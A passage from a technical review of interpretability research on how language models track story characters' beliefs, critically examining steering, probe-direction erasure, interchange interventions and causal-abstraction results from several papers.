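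Zhu and colleagues also steered in different places for each kind of probe, because they chose the 16 heads separately. The best heads for the protagonist label are in layer 10 and the best for the joint label are in layers 12 to 16, so the comparison changes both the direction and the location. Applying each direction in both sets of heads would separate the two effects.

### A push towards the old state

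The joint direction improved Mistral's false-belief answers but made its true-belief answers worse. It may do this by shifting every answer towards the old state of affairs, without carrying any information about what Noor believes. Suppose that Mistral usually gives the new state, such as almond milk in the pitcher, a higher probability than the old one, but by a smaller margin when the character missed the change. A constant shift towards the old state would then correct many false-belief answers and spoil only a few true-belief ones.

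A method from the psychology of perception, signal detection theory, gives a rough way to check this. If the strength of the leaning follows a normal distribution with the same spread in both kinds of story, the distance between the two distributions is

$$d = \Phi^{-1}(\text{true-belief accuracy}) + \Phi^{-1}(\text{false-belief accuracy})$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve. A constant push moves both distributions equally and leaves *d* unchanged. Without steering, *d* is about 1.2. With the joint direction it is 1.45, and with a random direction it is 1.44. Put differently, a constant push that lowered true-belief accuracy from 95% to 85% would be expected to raise false-belief accuracy to about 57%. Zhu and colleagues observed 66%, but with 100 stories in each condition the difference is within the margin of error. Some of the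 lost true-belief answers were also invalid rather than wrong, because strong steering made Mistral stray from the answer format more often, and the calculation ignores this.

The same pattern is clearer in DeepSeek. The joint direction raised its false-belief accuracy from 47% to 74% and lowered its true-belief accuracy from 73% to 63%, but the share of stories in which the model got both versions right rose only from 37% to 38%. The number of stories in which it got only the false-belief version right rose from 10 to 36 out of 100. In most of those stories, it presumably answered that the character had the old belief whether or not she had seen the change.

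Zhu and colleagues also took the joint direction they had found for forward belief and used it on the two other BigToM tasks:

| Model and task | True-belief, before and after | False-belief, before and after | Both versions, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, predicting an action | 92%, 90% | 30%, 40% | 26%, 33% |
| Mistral, inferring a belief from an action | 91%, 73% | 22%, 38% | 16%, 22% |
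| DeepSeek, inferring a belief from an action | 64%, 57% | 50%, 57% | 29%, 28% |

Action prediction shows a real but modest gain. When inferring beliefs from actions, both models gain no more on false-belief questions than they lose on true-belief ones. On ToMi, the benchmark with Evelyn and the belt, the direction from BigToM raised Mistral's false-belief accuracy from 63.8% to 71.0% and its overall accuracy from 66.0% to 67.9%. Zhu and colleagues take this transfer as a sign that the direction represents beliefs quite generally, but a direction that pushed the model towards answers matching the old state would transfer too, because on all these tasks a character who missed a change still believes in the old state.

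It would help to ask the steered model what the pitcher actually contains. If it still answers almond milk, the steering affects the belief it attributes to Noor. If it now answers oat milk, the steering affects how it represents the contents of the pitcher.

Mistral may still use information about what characters see. Its answers differ between the two endings even without steering, so something in the model responds to the difference and affects what it writes. But steering along the joint direction adds little evidence that the protagonist probe reads the same thing.

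### A vector from right and wrong statements

Bortoletto and colleagues got much larger improvements with a method that needs no probe, contrastive activation addition. They gave the model a story *p* followed by a positive statement *c*₊, and then the same story followed by a negative one, *c*₋. At each layer they averaged the difference in the residual stream over all the stories in the dataset *D*:

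$$v_l = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,\,c_+,\,c_-)\in D} \big[a_l(p, c_+) - a_l(p, c_-)\big]$$

Here *a* is the activation. They then multiplied the vector by a strength and added the result at every token after the prompt. In Llama-2-13B-chat, vectors computed from the forward-belief task raised the share of backward-belief stories that the model got right in both versions from 31% to 87%. The share was 48% with Zhu and colleagues' steering method.

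The exact numbers call for some caution because Bortoletto and colleagues used a different layer or strength for different columns of the same row. The backward-belief results for this model are 97% on true-belief stories, from layer 10, and 94% on false-belief stories and 87% on both, from layer 12. In the base version of Llama-2-7B, the forward-belief results come from layers 11, 31 and 0. The paper doesn't explain how they chose these settings, but no score in the table is below its baseline, and where nothing helped, the strength is zero. This pattern is what we would expect if they had picked the setting with the best score for each column. With three non-zero strengths and 40 layers, they would have had 120 combinations to pick from, and the best score would somewhat overstate the effect of steering. But this kind of selection can't produce a gain of 56 points by luck, and the 87% comes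 from a single setting, since a model has to get both versions right under the same steering.

Some of the smaller gains may have nothing to do with belief. Without steering, four of the twelve models scored exactly 44% on every task, whether on true-belief stories, false-belief stories or both together. Most likely, they always favoured the same answer letter, and the right letter was the same in both versions of a story. Steering often moved such models to 54% in every column, as if they had switched to the other letter. A model that always picks the same letter gets both versions right in about half of the stories, so getting both right is a weaker test than it seems. The result for Llama-2-13B-chat is far above that level.

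A constant push towards the old state can't explain it either, because the signal detection measure *d* rises from about 0.5 to at least 2.7. Bortoletto and colleagues added the same vector in every story, so the vector can't have carried information about which answer was right in a given story. The model must already have had information that distinguished the right answer from the wrong one, and the vector increased that information's effect on the answer. This is good evidence that the information can affect what the model does.

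### Belief or just the right answer

The vector may still stand for something other than belief. As before, let *s* and *n* be +1 or −1 according to whether the character sees the change and whether the statement names the new state. Suppose that they and their product each add a separate vector to the activation:

$$a = a_0 + s\,u_s + n\,u_n + sn\,u_{sn}$$

The statement that matches the character's belief has *n* = *s*, and the other has *n* = −*s*. Subtracting one activation from the other gives 2*s u*ₙ + 2*u*ₛₙ. If half of the stories have each ending, the first term averages out, and the contrastive vector is 2*u*ₛₙ. It points from wrong statements about what the character believes to right ones. (The paper describes the positive statement as "the true belief", which could also mean the one that is true in the story. The average would then be 2*u*ₙ, a push towards the new state, which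 should have hurt false-belief answers instead of improving them.)

In these stories, the statement that matches the character's belief is also the correct answer to the question, so the vector could encode either what she believes or which answer is correct. A vector that encodes correctness would improve answers to almost any question, including ones about what is in the pitcher.

Bortoletto and colleagues report a control that might have helped, with stories in which an irrelevant event replaces the swap. Steering improved accuracy there too, and they take this to show that it does no harm elsewhere. But a vector for correctness would also improve accuracy on these stories. The table is weak evidence in any case, because for all twelve models its accuracies, layers and strengths are identical to those in the forward true-belief column, so it may contain the same results twice.

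A more direct comparison would use a vector computed from true and false statements about geography or chemistry. If adding this vector improved answers about Noor as much as the belief vector did, there would be no reason to call the latter a belief vector. A vector specific to her beliefs should improve predictions about her without changing answers about capitals.

### Twenty standard deviations

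Even a well-chosen vector can push a model into states it never enters by itself. When Bortoletto and colleagues tried Zhu and colleagues' method on their own models, they used strengths of 10, 15 or 20 in every case where the method made a difference. A strength of 20 moves a head's activation by twenty standard deviations along the chosen direction, and activations from ordinary stories would hardly ever vary that much.

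If such a push changes the model's answer, later layers can respond to the direction. But they may respond only when the push is very large, so the smaller differences between ordinary stories along this direction may have no effect on the answer. Researchers could strengthen the evidence by limiting the push to the distance between the two endings of Noor's story. An interchange intervention, which copies in part of an activation from another story, also keeps the copied values within the normal range.

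### Why removing one direction is not enough

Removing information partly avoids the problem of unnaturally large values, and it tests whether the model needs what the probe reads. Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Bortoletto and colleagues removed the belief direction from a model. The obvious test would be to delete the probe's direction from the activations and see whether the model's predictions about Noor get worse.

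Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, shows why this isn't enough. Most of the experiments use small networks that track a simple quantity, such as whether a string has contained an odd or even number of ones. Jiang deleted a probe's direction and trained a fresh probe on what remained. In 58 of 60 cases, the fresh probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

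A network can easily store the same information twice. Suppose an activation has two components that both record a quantity *y*, and the probe uses only the first. Deleting the probe's direction turns (*y*, *y*) into (0, *y*), and a new probe can still read *y* from the second component. The deletion will make the model worse if it relies on the first component but not if it relies on the second, so neither result shows whether the model needs *y*.

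Jiang then removed directions one after another, as Elazar and colleagues had done, and some conclusions reversed. On two of the three tasks, deleting one direction had reduced the networks' above-chance accuracy by less than 5%. Deleting the whole set reduced it by between 78% and 98% in nine out of ten combinations of network and task, while deleting equally many random directions reduced it by at most 3.9%, so the networks had been relying on the information. On the third task, counting how deeply brackets are nested, the procedure reached its limit of 100 directions out of 128, and deleting that many random directions also greatly reduced accuracy.

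In one training run on odd and even strings, however, deleting 23 directions stopped a linear probe from reading the quantity, but the network still solved the task as well as before. This is a clearer example of readable but unnecessary information than finding no effect after deleting one direction.

Beliefs would be harder to erase than these quantities. Mistral's ten best protagonist heads have almost the same accuracy, so erasing the label from one would leave it readable in the other nine. The procedure also removes only what a linear probe can read. If researchers erased the combination of what the character saw and what the statement says, but left the two facts in place, the next layer could combine them again. If they erased the facts too, the model would lose more than Noor's belief, so the loss of that belief might not be what made its predictions worse. In larger pretrained models,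 Jiang often couldn't completely erase even a simple quantity. Only 4 of 16 attempts reduced the probe's performance to chance before reaching the limit of 256 directions.

Llama-2-70B would be a better subject than Mistral, which gets so many false-belief questions wrong that it has little accuracy to lose. Llama-2-70B chose the right answer in 87% of the false-belief stories without any steering. After the erasure, a fresh probe should fail to read Noor's belief, and the model should answer questions about her false beliefs less accurately than it does after random deletions. It should still answer correctly when asked what is in the pitcher.

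### Dormant pathways

An intervention can also succeed for the wrong reason. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) examines experiments that replace only the part of an activation that lies in a chosen subspace, such as a single direction. It shows that the output can change as if a feature had a different value, even though the model doesn't normally use that subspace to represent the feature. The intervention activates what the paper calls a "dormant parallel pathway".

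A simplified example shows how. Let the first component of an activation be +1 if Noor believes in oat milk and −1 if she believes in almond milk, but suppose that no later layer reads it. Let the second component affect the answer, but be 0 in every ordinary story. A researcher picks the diagonal direction between the two and replaces the part of an oat-milk activation along it with the same part of an almond-milk activation:

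$$(1,\,0) \;\rightarrow\; (0,\,-1)$$

The second component is now −1, a value it never takes in ordinary stories, and the answer switches to almond milk. The direction mixes a component that doesn't affect the answer with one that the model doesn't otherwise use to produce it, so the switch only appears to show that the researcher has found the model's representation of Noor's belief.

Methods that search for the direction with the greatest effect on the output are most prone to this problem, because including the second component can increase that effect. The second component doesn't help an ordinary probe predict anything, since it is always 0. But Jiang points out that researchers often rescale all components to the same spread before they train a probe. Converting the weights back to the original scale then inflates the weights on components that hardly vary, so the resulting direction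 may run along an axis that the model scarcely uses.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition of an illusion is too broad. They show that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under it. They also attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their interventions. The two sides are closer than the titles suggest. Makelov and colleagues don't consider such interventions unfit for interpreting models and ask what further evidence these interventions need, while Wu and colleagues grant that the examples have helped the field.

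Some of that evidence is fairly easy to get for a belief direction. Researchers can split the direction into a component that changes the answer and one that doesn't, then check whether the first component differs between ordinary stories in which Noor sees the swap and ones in which she misses it. In the simplified example, that component is 0 in both kinds of story.

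## Tracing how a model works out what a character believes

Steering or erasing a direction can show that a model's answers depend on it, but not how the model computed the information it encodes. A few researchers have tried to reconstruct the whole computation, from the words of a story to the answer about what a character believes. They propose a possible series of steps, then change the model's activations in ways that should produce a particular answer if the model follows those steps. So far, this work has produced the strongest evidence that language models follow an orderly procedure when they answer questions about beliefs.

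### Matching an algorithm to a network

Causal abstraction is a way of testing whether a neural network works like a simpler algorithm. Researchers write an algorithm that could solve the task, with one or more variables between its input and output. They then match each variable to a part of the network, such as the residual stream at one token after one layer. If the match is right, changing that part of the network should affect its answer in the same way as changing the variable affects the algorithm's answer. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement between the answers doesn't by itself show where the variables are in the network, so the matching needs separate support.

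To make the changes, researchers use interchange interventions. They run the network on two inputs, an original *o* and a counterfactual *c*. They save the chosen part of the activations from the run on *c*, put it in place of the same part in the run on *o*, and let the network finish. They do the same with the variable in the algorithm. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of the *N* pairs of inputs for which the two answers agree:

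$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\,M_{h \leftarrow h(c_i)}(o_i) = A_{V \leftarrow V(c_i)}(o_i)\,\Big]$$

Here *M* is the network, *h* is the part that researchers replace, *A* is the algorithm, and *V* is the matching variable. The bracket equals 1 if the answers agree and 0 if they don't.

If researchers copy the last token's activation after the last layer, the network will give the answer to *c* however it works, because almost no computation remains. The best pairs of inputs are therefore those for which the algorithm's answer after the swap differs from its answers to both *o* and *c*, since a network is unlikely to give that answer by accident.

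### Bob, Carla and two drinks

In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) applied this method to questions about characters' beliefs. They wrote a new dataset, CausalToM, because BigToM's stories are hard to alter one detail at a time. For example, if opening a gate releases flood water, the rest of the story makes no sense if the gate stays closed. The new stories are much simpler. In one, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model has to say what one of them believes a container holds, or answer "unknown" if the character has no belief about it.

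Most of the models they tried couldn't do this reliably, so they analysed the three that scored above 80% both with and without a statement about who can see whom. The table adds two weaker models for comparison.

| Model | Accuracy without the statement | Accuracy with the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 95.2% | 92.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 88.3% | 97.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 96.2% | 91.2% |
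| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72.2% | 31.0% |
| Llama-2-13B (base) | 32.8% | 11.7% |

Suppose the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. Prakash and colleagues propose that the model arrives at "coffee" like this:

1. It numbers the characters, containers and drinks in order of appearance. Bob, the bottle and beer get marker 1, and Carla, the cup and coffee get marker 2.
2. It attaches to each drink the markers of the character and container that go with it. Coffee now carries "character 2, container 2".
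3. When the question comes, it looks up the markers of the character and container in the question. For Carla and the cup, these are also "character 2, container 2".
4. It finds the drink that carries the same pair and retrieves that drink's own marker, "drink 2".
5. It finds the drink with this marker and retrieves the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call the fourth step the binding lookback and the fifth the answer lookback. In a lookback, the model makes two copies of a marker. It keeps one copy, the address, at an earlier token, next to information it may need later, and moves the other, the pointer, to a later token. An attention head at the later token takes information mostly from the earlier tokens that best match its query, so a pointer that matches an address retrieves the information stored beside it. This may be efficient because the model processes the story before it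 reaches the question, so it can label the facts first and later retrieve only the one it needs.

To test the answer lookback, the researchers paired the story with a counterfactual in which Carla's cup comes first and contains tea. The question is still about Carla and the cup, so the counterfactual's answer is "tea", and the marker that leads to it is "drink 1". The researchers copied the residual stream at the last token, a colon, from the counterfactual into the original. If that vector already contained the word for the drink, the model should output "tea". If it contained only the marker, the model should retrieve drink 1 from the original story and output "beer", which isn't the right answer to either input.

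Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, consistently answered "beer" when the copied vector came from layers 34 to 52. When the vector came from layer 56 or later, the model answered "tea" in all 80 pairs. The model therefore seems to retrieve the word between layers 52 and 56, and to have only a marker before that. This result makes it very likely that the true rate of "tea" answers is above 96%, but only for stories that are built from the same template and that the model answers correctly.

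They tested the earlier steps in similar ways:

| What they copied | Predicted answer | Layers where the model gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors of the characters and containers, with those of the drinks held fixed | The other drink in the original story | 20–34 |
| Vectors of the drinks, from a version with the two sentences in reverse order | The other drink in the original story | 33–38 |
| Vector of the last token, before the answer lookback | The other drink in the original story | 34–52 |
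| Vector of the last token, after the answer lookback | The drink in the counterfactual | After 56 |

The researchers also ran a version of the character and container test in which the swap should have no effect. They let the model recompute the drinks' vectors, so the altered markers reached both the address and the pointer. Because the two still matched, the model should have retrieved the original drink. As predicted, the swap no longer had a reliable effect. The account is harder to dismiss because it correctly predicted when the intervention would fail, as well as when it would succeed.

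Copying a whole vector moves everything in it, so Prakash and colleagues also looked for a smaller part that would have the same effect. They replaced only the components along a few directions:

$$h_{\text{new}} = W h_c + (I - W)\,h_o$$

The vectors *h*ₒ and *h*꜀ come from the runs on *o* and *c*, and the matrix *W* keeps only the parts that lie along the chosen directions. The answer swaps also worked when the researchers copied only these parts. In the Qwen model and the larger Llama, they lacked the computing power for this and copied only whole vectors, but found the same pattern. The pattern also held in Qwen for stories with three characters.

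### When Bob can see what Carla does

The algorithm described so far does not cover perception. If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla, he should also know what is in her cup. Prakash and colleagues propose a third lookback to handle this. The model creates a marker at the sentence that states who can see whom. It leaves one copy there and carries another forward to the question, where it matches the two copies and retrieves information about the character Bob observed.

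The original story for this test says that Bob can't see Carla, so the answer about the cup is "unknown". In the counterfactual he can. The researchers copied the vectors of the visibility sentence, those of the later tokens, or both, and checked whether the answer changed from "unknown" to the drink:

- Copying only the visibility sentence worked in layers 10 to 23.
- Copying only the question and the tokens after it worked after layer 31.
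- Copying both worked from layer 10 onwards.

Between layers 24 and 31, copying at the sentence alone or at the question alone is not enough. This gap should not exist if the information simply moved from the sentence to the question. A lookback explains it, because the pointer has to match the address, and replacing only one of them breaks the match. Copying both together restores it.

It is less clear what the model retrieves. Prakash and colleagues think it is the observed character's marker, and they have some support, since blocking attention from the visibility sentence to earlier sentences interfered with the answer. But with only two characters, retrieving "the other person's drink" would lead to the same answer as retrieving a more detailed record of what Bob saw. Stories with three characters could distinguish these possibilities, but none of the three models solved them consistently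 when the characters could see one another.

### What the tested account adds to a probe

A probe needs a label that a researcher has chosen, but researchers found the markers in CausalToM through their effects. Someone trying to decode Carla's belief probably wouldn't have chosen "drink 1 or drink 2" as the label, yet for about twenty layers this distinction determines the model's answer at the last token.

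The markers also suggest a new correlate to check in the older experiments, because BigToM's stories always mention the old state before the new one. If a model marks Noor's oat milk as 1 and the almond milk as 2, a direction that seems to correspond to her outdated belief might only correspond to the first of two alternatives. Similarly, a push towards the old state could explain some of the steering results, but that might be a push towards marker 1. Stories that mention the new state first would distinguish the effect of the old state from the effect of marker 1.

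The swaps also largely avoid the worry that a probe, rather than the model, computes the character's belief. When researchers copy a whole vector, they train nothing on the correct beliefs, so no classifier can have computed them. The swaps can also cause the model to make mistakes about a character. With the other marker, it wrongly answers that Carla believes the cup contains beer.

The algorithm also predicts what should happen on other inputs, which a probe's accuracy does not. Prakash and colleagues tested some of these predictions on BigToM with Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In their example, the right answer to a story about milk is "almond milk", the second of two alternatives. The counterfactual is an unrelated story whose answer, "thrilling plot", is the first of two. If the algorithm is right, copying the last token's vector from the counterfactual into the milk story should change the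 answer to the first alternative, "oat milk". It did when the vector came from layers 33 to 51. After layer 59, the model answered "thrilling plot" instead. These ranges are close to those for CausalToM.

Prakash and colleagues call the BigToM results preliminary because they couldn't repeat all their experiments on that dataset. They also found that the directions carrying the markers differed significantly between the two datasets. The model may use the same procedure for both but store its variables in different places, in which case a probe trained on one dataset could fail on the other. This possibility weakens failed transfer as evidence against a common procedure, and it means that a single "belief direction" may not exist.

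The account is limited as an explanation of the probing results because it comes from different models. Bortoletto and colleagues' protagonist probes reached about 80% on Llama-2-13B, one of the models that mostly failed CausalToM. The probes may have found an early or unreliable form of the same procedure, or something else.

### Belief, or who filled what

Nothing in the first five steps is specific to belief. The algorithm would make the same predictions if it were renamed "who filled which container with what". Earlier research on how models track objects and their properties had already found ordering markers, and Prakash and colleagues present belief tracking as a use of this general ability.

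The stories make the ambiguity worse. In the examples that Prakash and colleagues print, each container has only one filling, which nobody changes, and the prompt includes the rule that characters form beliefs only by acting or by observing an action. Bob and Carla are therefore either right about a container or have no belief about it. CausalToM thus tests whether a model can distinguish what a character knows from what she doesn't, which is part of tracking beliefs, but not whether it can attribute a false belief to her. The evidence on false beliefs comes from the BigToM experiments.

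But a representation of belief can use general machinery. Anyone who keeps track of what several people believe has to match each belief to the right person, and it would be odd if a model did this in a separate way for beliefs. The result would count as a representation of belief because of how the model updates it. Bob's belief about a cup of coffee depends on what he saw, whereas whether he owns the cup does not. The visibility lookback is therefore more plausibly about belief than the binding lookback.

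A direct comparison would need a story in which a character can be wrong about what he is carrying. Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer and carries it around. Carla later replaces the beer with tea, and Bob either sees her do it or doesn't. He is carrying tea in both versions, but if he missed the change, he believes it is beer. Researchers could ask the model both what Bob believes is in the bottle and what he is carrying in it.

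They could first copy a drink marker from a run with the belief question into a run with the carrying question. If the answer changes to the drink with that marker, the two questions share the answer lookback. They could then copy the vectors of the sentence about what Bob saw from one version of the story into the other:

| Answer about Bob's belief | Answer about what he carries | Likely explanation |
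|---|---|---|
| Changes | Stays "tea" | The model uses what Bob saw to work out his belief, separately from the facts |
| Changes | Also changes | The swap affects what the model takes to have happened |
| Stays the same | Stays "tea" | The model doesn't use what it stores at that sentence, or has already copied it elsewhere |

Researchers should repeat the second swap across layers and include the later tokens, because an address and a pointer may have to change together.

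Steele and colleagues, whose test with painted cups came up earlier, also compared belief with reality. They gave models one sentence about what colour Anna believes a cup to be and another about its real colour. They then used distributed alignment search, which trains a small set of directions so that swapping the activations along them changes the answer as predicted. They found directions that control which colour the model reports as Anna's belief. The same directions had 87% to 95% as much effect on the answer about the real colour, so the directions appear to hold a colour without marking it as believed or real.

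The model seems to separate belief from reality at the end of the question, where other directions select which colour it reports. Steele and colleagues call these directions a router. To test it, they copied the router from a question about somebody's belief about a different object in a different colour. The model switched from the cup's real colour to the one Anna believed it to be, in every case and in all the model families they tested. If the router carried a colour, the answer should have changed to the other object's colour. A router for reality had the opposite effect, and neither router had much of the other's effect.

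In a side result, they found that a linear probe on the colour words in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could tell perfectly, in layers 1 to 28, whether a colour came from the belief sentence or the reality sentence. But at those words, the directions that controlled the colour in the answer did not distinguish between the two sentences. The model may still use what the probe found, for instance as an address that helps the router find the right sentence. But the probe's accuracy alone would have suggested that the model separates belief from reality at the colour words, whereas the swaps suggest that it does so at the question.

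Anna's belief is easy to find when the text states it, so Steele and colleagues also used stories in which the model has to infer it from which painter the observer saw. Changing that painter changed the model's answer in about 99% of cases. Directions they trained only on stated beliefs also controlled inferred ones, and directions trained only on inferred beliefs controlled stated ones. In the base models, the directions kept 74% to 97% of their usual effect across this transfer. This suggests that a belief the model infers ends up in the same form as one it reads. A rule that only matched the wording about seeing would not explain the transfer. The result does not show that the model uses that form only for beliefs.

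This mechanism probably isn't specific to belief. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) reports that, in three model families, directions trained on belief also controlled answers about fiction, other times and counterfactual situations, and vice versa. It concludes that belief "is not specially separated" from the others. A statement can be false in reality but true in a novel or according to Anna, so it makes sense for a model to process the two in the same way. Unlike a novel's contents, though, Anna's belief depends on what she could see from where she stood. If any part of the computation is specific to belief, it is more likely to be the step from what Anna saw to the colour than the place where the model stores the colour.

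*Mechanist* (2026), which presents an AI system for research on how models work, reports a finer division, with separate "belief heads" for personal and attributed beliefs in Pythia models and similar heads in OLMo. During Pythia-1B's training, the effect of masking these heads changed in step with the model's ability to handle the two kinds of belief. Separate heads are compatible with a shared store, since different heads can read from or write to the same directions. However, "belief" here means an attitude that the text states, so the heads may play no part in inferring what a character thinks from what she saw.

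### Whether any algorithm could be made to fit

Causal abstraction has a problem of its own that resembles the one with powerful probes. Researchers don't have to swap activations as they are. They can first apply a reversible function *φ* to them, swap some components of the result, and then undo the function:

$$h_{\text{new}} = \phi^{-1}\big(S\,\phi(h_c) + (I - S)\,\phi(h_o)\big)$$

The matrix *S* selects the components to swap. If *φ* is a rotation, this means swapping along certain directions, as in distributed alignment search. But the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require *φ* to be linear, and if a model stores beliefs nonlinearly, a nonlinear *φ* may be the only way to find them.

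Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without any limit on *φ*, one can match practically any algorithm to any network that solves the task. Their main assumptions are that different inputs never produce the same activation and that, for every possible answer, each layer has some activation that leads to it. Because of the first, *φ* can identify the input from the activation, as a lookup table would, and compute the algorithm's variable itself, even if the network doesn't. Because of the second, the inverse function can return an activation that makes the network give the desired answer.

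Sutter and colleagues also showed that this can happen in practice. In their example, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to name Juana. The algorithm has a variable for the order in which the names appear. With a nonlinear *φ*, they reached an intervention accuracy of 100% on Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. By the same standard, one could "find" a belief-tracking algorithm in an untrained model.

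One reply is to allow only linear functions. With these, the match was close to perfect only in the fully trained model and roughly followed the model's own progress on the task, as one would hope. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adds that no pretrained large language model was known to have a causal variable in nonlinear form. This is some reason to prefer linear functions, but researchers have mostly looked for linear variables, so they were unlikely to find many nonlinear ones. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear results but say that they can't justify this formally. Their linear functions sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did, which suggests that linear functions can learn part of the task too.

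A second reply is to test the match on new material. Sutter and colleagues' nonlinear function failed when the training and test sentences contained different names. Their theorem guarantees that a suitable *φ* exists, but not that one can learn it from limited data or that it will work on other inputs. High accuracy on new names, objects and kinds of story is therefore much better evidence than high accuracy on material similar to the training data.

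The objection has little force against Prakash and colleagues' main results. They copied whole vectors without altering them or training any function. They could choose only the token and the layer, and the effects held over long runs of neighbouring layers. Their smaller swaps involved training, but only to select from a fixed set of directions. The objection applies more strongly to Steele and colleagues' router, because they trained its directions to produce the predicted answers.

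*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even linear functions can mislead in that case. In its hypothetical example, a neuron records whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman but affects nothing. Another direction in the same layer determines whether the next verb is singular or plural. A diagonal direction between the two links them, so swapping a man for a woman along it turns "is" into "are". The model seems to make verbs agree with gender, although it has no such rule. Distributed alignment search found features of this kind in real models, in a grammar task and in two-digit addition. Unlike the dormant pathways that Makelov and colleagues described, the direction that changes the answer is also active on ordinary inputs.

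That difference matters for one of the checks on the router. Steele and colleagues deleted its directions from ordinary runs, with no swap. In OLMo-2-7B, this lowered accuracy on belief questions from 96% to 0%, and deleting the reality router lowered accuracy on reality questions from 100% to 2%. Deleting random directions had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the model uses something in the routers' directions. But a parasite feature also contains a direction that the model uses, so deleting it could do similar damage. The router's behaviour on new wording is more reassuring. Directions trained on "believes" also worked for "reckons" and "is convinced", though the team tested this in only one model and all three phrases introduce a belief in the same way.
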